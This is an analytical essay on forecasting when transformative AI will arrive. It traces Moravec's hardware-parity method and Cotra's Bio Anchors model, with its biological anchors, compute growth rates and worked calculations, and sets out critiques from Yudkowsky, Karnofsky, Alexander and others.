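The 1988 forecast was wrong about AI, even though the hardware came early. In 2010 no computer system resembled a general intelligence. Computers could translate documents roughly and recognise speech fairly well, but the best entry in that year's ImageNet competition left the correct label out of its five guesses for 28 per cent of pictures.

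Moravec's 1998 article contains a partial explanation. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the computers available to AI researchers hardly improved, because as prices fell, people bought more machines instead of faster ones. A fast supercomputer therefore did little for AI if its owners were using it to simulate the weather. AI researchers in 2002 also didn't know how to train large neural networks well, and they wouldn't have learned how straight away even with a free supercomputer.

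By the time home computers reached 10¹⁴, AI was far more capable. OpenAI's GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs in 2020, though it often got facts and simple arithmetic wrong. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Supporters of hardware parity can fairly point out that AI improved quickly in the decade Moravec had named. But the leading models ran in data centres, on many chips far more powerful than a home computer's.

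Moravec also expected full human ability to arrive later than the hardware for it. He compared advancing computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He thought it would cover the highest peaks, which he labelled locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century, by about 2048. Neither that date nor Kurzweil's 2029 has arrived, so only the 1988 forecast has clearly been wrong about AI.

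Yudkowsky argues that the method is unsound. He says the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at any given level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first. The chess program on a phone illustrates the other two, since twelve years of software improvements made most of Deep Blue's speed unnecessary. Yudkowsky is also confident that a skilled enough designer could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations than the brain, partly because chips can perform a billion sequential steps per second, while neurons can perform a few hundred at most. That seems likely, but we can't use it to predict when such a designer will appear.

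Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec argues that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. This is correct if computers double in speed every year, since a hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings. But the number of operations that graphics chips perform per dollar has recently doubled only about every two and a half years. At that pace, the same errors shift the date by more than 16 years, and the two ends of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, give dates 33 years apart.

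### A current chip against the estimates

Data centres began installing Nvidia's B200 chip in large numbers in 2025. It performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and about twice as many at 8 bits.

| Estimate of what the brain requires | FLOP/s | B200 chips needed for speed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse count, low end | 10¹³ | less than 1% of one |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | about 5% of one |
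| Carlsmith's central judgement | 10¹⁵ | about half of one |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 |
| Synapse count, high end | 10¹⁷ | 45 |
| Energy limit, one bit per FLOP | 7 × 10²¹ | about 3 million |

By Carlsmith's central judgement, a single chip is already fast enough, but memory is a tighter constraint. Each chip holds about 192 gigabytes, so storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take more than 500 chips. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands, enough for every estimate in the table except the last. If AGI needed only enough hardware to run it, the leading companies would have had enough for years.

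### The cost of producing a mind

Hardware parity covers only the computation needed to run a finished program, and training one takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

The gap is even larger for language models. Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. In training, each weight takes about six operations per token instead of two, because the computer also has to calculate the corrections:

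6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A computer just fast enough to run this model at ten tokens a second would need about 150,000 years to train it. Meta trained it on up to 16,000 chips at once, using about 31 million chip-hours in total. Companies can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but they have to pay it before anyone can use the model. A forecaster who considers only when a machine can run such a model will therefore predict a date long before anyone can afford to train one.

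In 1998 Moravec did distinguish, in passing, between training a robot's program and running it. He expected factories to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside each robot, and then copy the results into every robot. Given his estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second for the robot, the factory computer would perform 10¹⁷ per second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. That is within a factor of about twelve of what Meta used. But he left training out of his date, which depended only on the price of the computer in the home.

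A brain also takes a long time to train. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 30 years of a person's life, and evolution had already shaped it before birth. Carlsmith estimated the brain's speed partly so that his colleague Ajeya Cotra could estimate how much computation it might take to train a machine of similar ability.

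## Forecasting from the cost of training: the Bio Anchors model and its errors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) presents a model, usually called Bio Anchors, for estimating when a company could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). Cotra released it as a draft and warned in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that its estimates were "very much in flux". It still became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s.

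Cotra asks about a single trained model that would be transformative if companies ran many copies of it. She has in mind world economic growth rising from about 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent.

### From training compute to a date

Cotra starts with the compute it would take to train such a model using the methods of 2020. Nobody knows this number, so she takes a wide range of values from biology and gives each a probability. For each value she then follows two quantities over time:

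compute needed = N / 2^(t/h)

compute affordable = dollars × FLOP per dollar

N is the compute required with 2020 methods, and t is the number of years since 2020. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute (*algorithmic progress*), and h is the time they take to halve the requirement. The first quantity falls and the second rises, and the forecast is the year in which they cross.

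*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's assumptions about the other inputs. She expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She expected a company to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040. After that, she capped spending at 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. She based this cap on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7 per cent of a year's American GDP, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6 per cent at its peak, both spread over several years.

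Suppose N is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, h is 3 years, and a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. By 2047 the price of compute has fallen by a factor of about 1,800, so a dollar buys 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If American GDP grows by 3 per cent a year from $21 trillion, the spending limit is about $470 billion. This gives:

Affordable: 4.7 × 10¹¹ × 1.8 × 10²⁰ ≈ 8 × 10³¹ FLOP

Needed: 3 × 10³⁴ / 2⁹ ≈ 6 × 10³¹ FLOP

A year earlier the company would have fallen slightly short, so this value of N gives a date of about 2047. A larger N gives a later date. To find the probability of transformative AI by a given year, Cotra adds up the probabilities of the values of N that a company could afford by then.

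According to a 2022 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, the model gave a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra uses six biological anchors, and gives each a probability of being roughly the right guide to the minimum compute needed. These are her figures:

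| Anchor | Taken from biology | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's speed and the size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed and the length of a generation | 10³⁸ | 15% |
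| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of the above | | More than evolution | 10% |

Later summaries don't always match the report. Epoch AI, for example, gives the short horizon a weight of 15 per cent and the long horizon 20 per cent, and puts their medians at 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP. In the last row Cotra assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century, which is why her probabilities level off well below 100 per cent.

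The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra started from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs by about age 32 and multiplied it by 1,000, partly because AI needs far more data than a child. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Children may also inherit useful expectations about faces, objects and language from evolution, which a machine would have to learn.

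Even 10²⁷ FLOP seemed too low to Cotra, because the range around it included amounts that companies had already used. DeepMind, for example, had used 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. She reasoned that if so little were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's range and raised its median to 10²⁸.

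Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks the lifetime anchor deserves much more than 5 per cent of the weight. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he points out that one of Cotra's main objections to the anchor is that it doesn't fit the amount of data current networks need. That objection loses its force if researchers find a learning method closer to the brain's. Cotra had considered this possibility but knew of no plausible way to find such a method quickly.

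### Horizon length

For the three neural-network anchors, Cotra assumes that the model will be about as large as a brain and will learn much as networks did in 2020. The training compute is then:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to read three or four words. Cotra sets F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. D is the number of separate pieces of feedback the model needs, and it grows with the number of weights in the network. H is the *horizon length*, the amount of experience the model needs to get one informative piece of feedback.

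Horizon length measures how long a learner waits for feedback during training. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, so its horizon is about a second, while someone learning to run a company may wait years to find out whether a strategy worked. A finished model may be able to do tasks much longer than its training horizon.

In one of her examples, Cotra puts D at 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of weights. Her central guess for P is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses, so D is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴. With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds:

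10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

This is close to her median of 10³⁸ for the long horizon, but for the short horizon the same formula gives about twenty times her figure. She used ranges for all the inputs, so single values reproduce her results only roughly.

Cotra's short horizon runs from 1 second to 17 minutes, her medium horizon from there to about 12 days, and her long horizon from there to 32 years. (She gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, apparently by mistake.) Because H multiplies everything else, increasing it from one second to 32 years raises the training compute a billionfold. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

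Her argument for a long horizon starts from her doubt that researchers could design by hand a system that learns new skills from as little data as a person needs. They would have to use the slow standard training method to find a network that learns quickly by itself, an approach called *meta-learning*. Evolution produced fast learners by selecting among animals over whole generations. Similarly, it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar networks learns better.

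But trainers can often shorten the wait for feedback. A child brushes its teeth because a parent approves now, without working out the effects twenty years later, and people can reward an AI in the same way. A model might also learn the short steps in a long chain of reasoning separately, and it might need only a few long examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts much longer. It beat strong human players mainly through fast tactics, which made up for mediocre strategy.

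Cotra also applied her formula to a smaller problem that partly tests it. She estimated the compute needed to train a network to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Assuming a horizon of one hour, 3 billion weights and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, she arrived at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million in 2020. Meta used nearly twice as much compute for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Yet leading models still failed almost all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in March 2026, and came close to the human benchmark only later that year. Developers had passed the predicted amount of compute by then, but they had used most of it to train other skills, so the estimate may not have been far off.

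### The genome

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify every connection in the brain. Evolution therefore searched among compact sets of instructions for growing a brain, not among all possible brains. For the genome anchor, Cotra supposes that AI researchers could search in a similarly compact way, using a model with about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters instead of 3 × 10¹⁴. This model would need as much computation to run as the larger one, and its horizon would be about five years.

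She doubted that anyone could soon design such a network, because it would perform millions of operations per weight at each step, while ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100. She was also doubtful because the mouse genome is about the same size as ours. By this reasoning, it should have cost only about $2 million to train a program that learns new games quickly, and nobody had managed it. She preferred to treat the genome as a hint about how many *long* examples a more ordinary network would need.

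### How much evolution computed

The evolution anchor has attracted the most criticism, although it takes only one line to calculate:

time since the first neurons × computation per second in all nervous systems

Cotra puts the first neurons about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the second term she uses nematodes, tiny worms that exist in enormous numbers. She assumes that about 10²¹ small animals were alive at any one time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s:

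10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Including larger animals wouldn't change the answer much. Seven billion people performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each add up to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and for most of evolution there were no people.

Some criticisms would lower the figure. Evolution did not keep populations to the minimum needed, and animals often survived by luck. Researchers could simulate fewer animals and test them more fairly. If a thousandth of the population were enough, the total would fall to 10³⁸. Estimates based on energy are slightly lower than Cotra's estimate, which is based on a count of worms. Converting animals' food into FLOP gives a ceiling of about 2 × 10⁴⁰, and converting only the energy their brains use gives about 6 × 10⁴⁰.

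Other criticisms would raise the estimate. Cotra counts only nervous systems, but a simulated worm also needs a body and an environment. If simulating these took 10⁷ FLOP/s per worm, a thousand times as much as simulating its neurons, the total would be 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows how detailed the environment would have to be, so this figure could be far too high or too low.

Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck. People could only find themselves on a planet where it had succeeded, even if it had failed on 999 similar ones. In that case, a researcher repeating the process should expect to need a thousand attempts, which again gives 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Cotra left her figure at 10⁴¹ partly because she expected some of the omissions to offset the savings.

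None of these corrections would have changed her median date much. She gave the anchor a probability of only 10 per cent, and most of its range was already more computation than a company could afford in 2052. With the inputs from the example above, a company could by then afford the equivalent of about 6 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. The median would be about the same whether evolution had used a hundred thousand or a hundred million times that amount.

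### Revised dates

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. In a published discussion with Kokotajlo and the economist Ege Erdil in November 2023, she estimated that AI would be able to do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs in about 13 years, or around 2036. This is a different milestone, so the two dates aren't directly comparable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March 2026, she wrote that her software engineering forecasts from that January already seemed "much too conservative", but she did not give a new date for transformative AI.

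Other people got very different dates by changing the inputs that have nothing to do with biology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting events. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and left her anchors unchanged:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
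| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The date moved by forty years, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow so slowly. That expectation was soon out of date, since by 2023 the most expensive known training run had already cost more than they predicted for 2024. They were closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, although the tournament asked only about image classifiers. (They didn't accept the rest of the model either. When the organisers asked them directly, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75 per cent chance by 2070, compared with the model's 35.)

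Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety lab Apollo Research, moved the forecast earlier instead. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he reran Cotra's code with faster algorithmic progress and other changes, and eventually settled on a median of 2030 or earlier for AGI.

### Alexander's diagnosis

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Cotra's model had many sound assumptions but produced a date that looked about twenty years too late. He attributed the error to her underestimating the growth of *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a company uses three times as much compute as last year, and better methods make each operation twice as useful, its effective compute has grown sixfold.

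Alexander draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, with algorithmic progress contributing about 1.3, which implies about 2.8 for physical compute. Effective compute actually grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, with algorithmic progress contributing 3 and physical compute 3.6. Cotra was therefore fairly close on spending and prices, though she didn't account for companies also making training runs longer.

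The time needed to increase effective compute by a given factor is:

years = log(factor) / log(growth per year)

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10¹². GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, so this leads to 10³⁵, close to the medium-horizon anchor. Correcting one input at a time shows which error mattered most:

| Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to grow by 10¹² |
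|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Correcting physical compute alone shortens the forecast by less than four years, while correcting algorithmic progress alone shortens it by more than eight. Counted from 2020, the forecast in the first row falls in about 2042 and the one in the last row in about 2032.

The first row gives an earlier date than Cotra's median of 2052 because growth slows down in her model. Her doubling times for the years after 2025 imply that effective compute would grow only about 2.4-fold a year, even before spending reached its limit. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude would take about 31 years. The single figure of 3.6 therefore overstates the long-run growth in her forecast.

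### Davidson's model

The same growth figure fits a later model better. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, extended Bio Anchors to include AI that helps with AI research. In his model, AI can do more and more of the work of improving algorithms and chips, which speeds up progress and lets AI take over still more of that work. Growth therefore accelerates as AGI approaches, and no single yearly figure describes it. According to Alexander, the change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

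Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into it. Constant growth of 10.7-fold a year gives about 2032, so most of the change from 2043 comes from recent measured growth rather than assumptions about AI speeding up its own development. Alexander thinks AI had barely begun to speed up its own development when he wrote, so that speedup can't explain why the original forecast was already so far behind.

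### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six networks they tested, the requirement halved about every 16 months.

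Cotra then lowered this rate to about 1.3-fold a year because she expected slower progress towards transformative AI, for which nobody has a test, than on a well-defined test such as ImageNet, which researchers can aim at directly. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3 and the later figure of 3. The rest arises because the study she started from had itself found a rate below 3.

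Alexander blames the choice of task. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings in compute. The measured rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and companies at the frontier work on hard ones. The blogger Nostalgebraist had already complained that this part of the forecast depended on a single paper about image classifiers.

However, the use of image classifiers doesn't fully explain the error. In December 2022 Epoch AI compared many image classifiers at different levels of accuracy and estimated that the compute needed had been halving about every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. A 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues found a halving time of about eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude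 in effective compute would take between 9.4 and 14.7 years, depending only on where in that range the halving time falls.

People also disagree about what to count. Some new methods, seemingly including the transformer, save more compute in large models than in small ones. If a new design halves the compute for a small model but cuts it tenfold for a large one, a researcher who tests it on small models will report a twofold gain, while a company training the largest models gets a tenfold gain. Developers also improve models after their main training, and older methods may be unable to match some of the resulting abilities with any practical amount of compute. Forecasters who try to include such gains have estimated improvements of 4- to 6-fold a year.

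Cotra's caution is still partly justified, because the figure of 3 describes progress on things researchers can measure, mainly predicting text and passing tests. Her model requires the rate at which the cost of training a *transformative* model falls, which nobody can measure before one exists. If AI improves more slowly at the abilities it still lacks than at text, 10.7 is too high for her model.

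Hobbhahn also criticised Cotra more generally for using a wide range of values for the training requirement but single values for algorithmic progress and the price of compute. Her 8 per cent chance by 2030 therefore included her uncertainty about the brain but left out most of her uncertainty about progress, even though she had said that she knew little about algorithmic progress and that her price forecasts were shaky. A range that included rapid algorithmic progress would have given early dates more probability.

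### How much the biology mattered

If Cotra's figure for a biological anchor is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the forecast date moves by 5.4 years when effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but by only 2.9 years when it grows 10.7-fold. Correcting the growth rate moves the date by almost ten years. At the slower rate, the anchor would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to move the date that far.

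The next table shows the same calculation for each anchor, starting from the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

| Anchor | Years after GPT-3 at 3.6-fold growth | Years after GPT-3 at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Short horizon | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| Genome | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| Medium horizon | 19.7 | 10.7 |
| Long horizon | 26.1 | 14.1 |
| Evolution | 31.5 | 17.0 |

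The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, but at the faster rate they are less than thirteen years apart. Even a large error in the biology therefore has a limited effect on the forecast. Alexander, for example, gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but this error would add only about four years at that rate.

Cotra also spread her probabilities over both high and low anchors, so their errors partly cancel. Alexander says the model's estimates barely change if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, though he admits this could be good luck. A forecaster who used the same growth rates but trusted only the lifetime anchor, or only the evolution anchor, would have got a very different date.

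We can partly check the first row of the table. At the measured growth rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ around the end of 2024. AI was very capable by then and has improved a great deal since, but by December 2026 it had not raised world growth to anything like 30 per cent a year. Either the anchor was too low, as Cotra thought, or companies need more time to put such models to use. The median was the middle of a wide range, so a few years' delay doesn't rule the anchor out.

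Cotra's horizon is the delay before a model gets feedback in training, not the length of the tasks it can do. Alexander thinks events have already ruled out the short horizon, because measurements by the evaluator METR show that AI can now do tasks that take people hours. But under Cotra's short-horizon anchor, skills learned from quick feedback carry over to long tasks. Today's models learned mostly by predicting the next word, so their success at longer tasks is, if anything, evidence for a short horizon. That evidence is not conclusive, because developers now also train models on long tasks and reward them only at the end.

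The choice of biological anchor matters more if effective compute grows more slowly. Once a company is spending 1 per cent of GDP on a single training run, its budget can grow only as fast as the economy. With GDP growth of 3 per cent and Cotra's rates of improvement in chip prices and algorithms, effective compute would grow less than 1.8-fold a year, and a thousandfold error in the anchor would move the date by about twelve years. If chips and algorithms also stopped improving, a company might be able to afford the short-horizon requirement but never the long-horizon one.

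## Can biology's use of resources date an engineered system?

Better data can correct the growth rates in Cotra's model, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, raised a more basic objection in 2021. He argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a forecaster can learn almost nothing about the date of AGI from the resources that a brain or evolution used.

### Yudkowsky's argument and the replies

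The argument he used against Moravec, set out in full, has five steps:

- AGI arrives when the computing power people have meets the computing power they need.
- The amount they need depends on how much they know about building minds, and it falls as they learn more.
- Nobody can graph the growth of this knowledge, or tell how much computing power each level of it requires.
- Biology supplies one figure, for minds that natural selection produced without any knowledge at all.
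- Engineers will use computation differently, so the figure doesn't carry over to them.

Few people dispute the first two steps. Cotra built both into her model.

The third step is more contentious, because Cotra did estimate how fast knowledge grows. She assumed that the computing requirement halves every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky argued that, at that pace, methods would have improved about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher with 2006 methods and fifty times the computing power should have been able to reproduce anything from 2021. He thought this absurd, because in 2006 researchers barely knew how to train a network of more than a few layers. In 2007 the leading entry in a contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 models, since nobody had a standard way to turn more computation into one better model.

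Later measurements were closer to his view. Epoch AI estimated a threefold yearly gain, which compounds to about 14 million-fold over fifteen years. But that rate is an average, so a forecaster can't use it to predict when the next large jump will come.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, answered the fourth step in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He agreed that evolution's total would make a poor central estimate, but he thought it clearly relevant because people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. If so, evolution's total is a ceiling on the computation needed.

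Yudkowsky came close to this himself when he suggested that anyone who insists on biology should imagine a scale running from the computation evolution used, which he put at 10⁴³ operations, down to what a single brain uses. Someone in 1960 with unlimited computing power might have had to re-run evolution. Training by gradual correction, as in today's networks, had since lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries would lower it again. He called this a way of making mostly the same errors and getting a slightly better answer. The scale implies that the requirement will fall but not how fast, so it can't provide a date.

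### Anchors as a soft upper bound

Karnofsky's main defence was that the anchors are for setting limits on the date. He argued this at length in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Cotra had argued similarly in her report that by the time a company can afford to build transformative AI by one workable route, somebody will probably have built it by that route or a cheaper one. If so, a new kind of AI would bring the date forward without making the calculation useless.

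Yudkowsky replied that this argument works only if the expensive route leads to AGI. He suspected that a GPT-style network would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, even if it were enlarged to the size of a brain. Karnofsky thought that something close to such a network was a strong contender for reaching AGI. Karnofsky's view has held up better, since developers still train transformers by backpropagation and the results are far beyond GPT-3. But these results don't test size alone, because developers have also added kinds of training that GPT-3 never had, such as rewarding a model for solving problems through long written reasoning.

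A ceiling also can't serve as a central estimate, because AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2045 would both fit a latest likely date of 2050. Cotra knew this but still treated her result as a rough central estimate because she expected errors in both directions. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for dates near 2025, when a lack of data or testing might hold companies back, and too low for dates near 2075, by which time researchers would probably have found another route to AGI.

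Yudkowsky had trouble being consistent here too. If the anchors were meaningless, he couldn't also say that they gave a date predictably too late. When an imaginary opponent in his essay points this out, he concedes that there is "some justice to that". He then says that the method tells us very little and that he has separate reasons for thinking Cotra's dates are too late.

He was also suspicious of the date. According to Platt's law, a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report pointed to 2050. Karnofsky answered that he drew a median nearer 2060 from the same analysis, and that he knew people who drew medians of fifteen years or less. He also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast looked impressive compared with the usual view at the time, that AI was nowhere close. Platt's law is a fair reason to check a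 thirty-year forecast for mistakes, but it doesn't show where they are.

### Did AI need a new paradigm?

Alexander's 2026 essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, mostly sides with Cotra. Alexander had understood Yudkowsky to predict a change so fundamental that no allowance for better algorithms could cover it, like the one that made aeroplanes possible between 1900 and 1920. He saw no such change between 2020 and 2026. More computation produced most of the improvement, and researchers could still express better methods as a multiple of computation. But he thinks Yudkowsky's conclusion was right, though not because of a fundamental change. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and Alexander thinks the first is happening.

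Alexander discusses one candidate for a new paradigm. Around 2024, developers began letting models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses much more computation per answer. Alexander considers this too small a change to count. A critic replied in 2026 that it was exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, because it gave developers a second way to use computation to make models more capable. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, was more capable than GPT-4.5 but probably took less computation to train. Others answered that the gain is limited because long reasoning soon becomes expensive for every user.

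The episode exposes a weakness in Alexander's defence, because being able to measure progress didn't make it predictable. Epoch AI could calculate the gain from better methods after the fact, but Cotra had greatly underestimated it in advance.

The same critic argued that estimating the compute AGI requires was always the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. An estimate built from five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. This doesn't hold if one of the guesses has no connection to the answer, and the critic thought that counting the computation in nematodes was a sign of that problem. Averaging several anchors helps only if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing.

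The criticism of the method is reasonable, but there isn't enough evidence to say that Cotra's training requirement was wrong, because nobody has built a transformative model and nobody knows what it takes to train one. The 2030 date from Davidson's corrected model suggests that her late date came mainly from the other inputs. If AGI arrives around 2030, her requirement will look roughly right, though a forecaster with no knowledge of biology could have picked a similar number by luck.

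### Testing the 20-watt comparison

Yudkowsky objected to forecasting AGI from the brain's use of resources by applying the same reasoning to power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI should arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that there is no more reason to expect it when computers can perform as many operations as a brain.

For a fair test, the two yardsticks should cover the same thing. A brain using 20 watts for thirty years consumes:

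20 watts × 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds = 1.9 × 10¹⁰ joules ≈ 5,300 kilowatt-hours

A human brain uses about as much energy in thirty years as ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945 that drew about 150 kilowatts, used in a day and a half. Carlsmith's central estimate implies that the brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in those thirty years. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 31 million chip-hours, on chips that draw 700 watts each.

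| | Brain, first 30 years | Llama 3, training | Ratio | When computers passed the brain's amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 5,300 kWh | 22 million kWh | 4,000 | 1940s |
| Computation | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 40 | About 2022 |

Neither energy nor computation gives the right date without adjustment, but energy is off by some eighty years and computation by at least four. Carlsmith's wider range for the brain's computation would put the date when machines matched it anywhere from about 2017 to 2025. The energy comparison therefore shows that matching a resource isn't enough to produce AGI, but not that all resources are equally uninformative.

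Energy was such a poor guide because engineers can waste almost any amount of it. ENIAC used about 30 joules for each addition. Nvidia's B200 uses less than a trillionth of a joule per operation, so the same energy now powers tens of trillions of times as much arithmetic. Computation is more closely tied to the task, since a program run on a more efficient chip performs the same operations and gives the same answers with less energy.

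Yudkowsky could reply that programs waste computation too, and recent figures support him. The computation needed for a given performance has lately fallen faster than the energy needed per operation. Between Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and the B200, the operations a chip performs per joule rose about 1.3-fold a year. Over a similar period, better methods cut the operations needed for a given performance by a factor of about three a year.

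### What a good yardstick would need

Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on energy seriously if several conditions held. Forecasters would have to be able to exclude wasted power, and AI would have to improve steadily as it used more of the rest. Machines would have to be just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use as they began to see and recognise speech. They would also need to have shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's level of power. Finally, there would have to be no better measure. He thought computation met these conditions much better than energy did.

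The condition about insects is the most useful because it would test the yardstick at a second level of computation. If machines matched an insect at an insect's level of computation and a mouse at a mouse's, a forecaster would have some reason to expect the same for people. Yudkowsky describes a test of this kind that failed. By Moravec's reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have rivalled a spider's vision and agility. They didn't, because they could perform enough operations but nobody had the programs. Karnofsky's condition is also loose, since "somewhere around" an insect's level could cover a large mismatch.

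Steady improvement with computation is now well established for language models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 of them and fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts performance from size and data:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. No model can remove the 1.69, because what people write is partly unpredictable. If a developer divides computation well between N and D, each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the rest of the loss by about 30 per cent.

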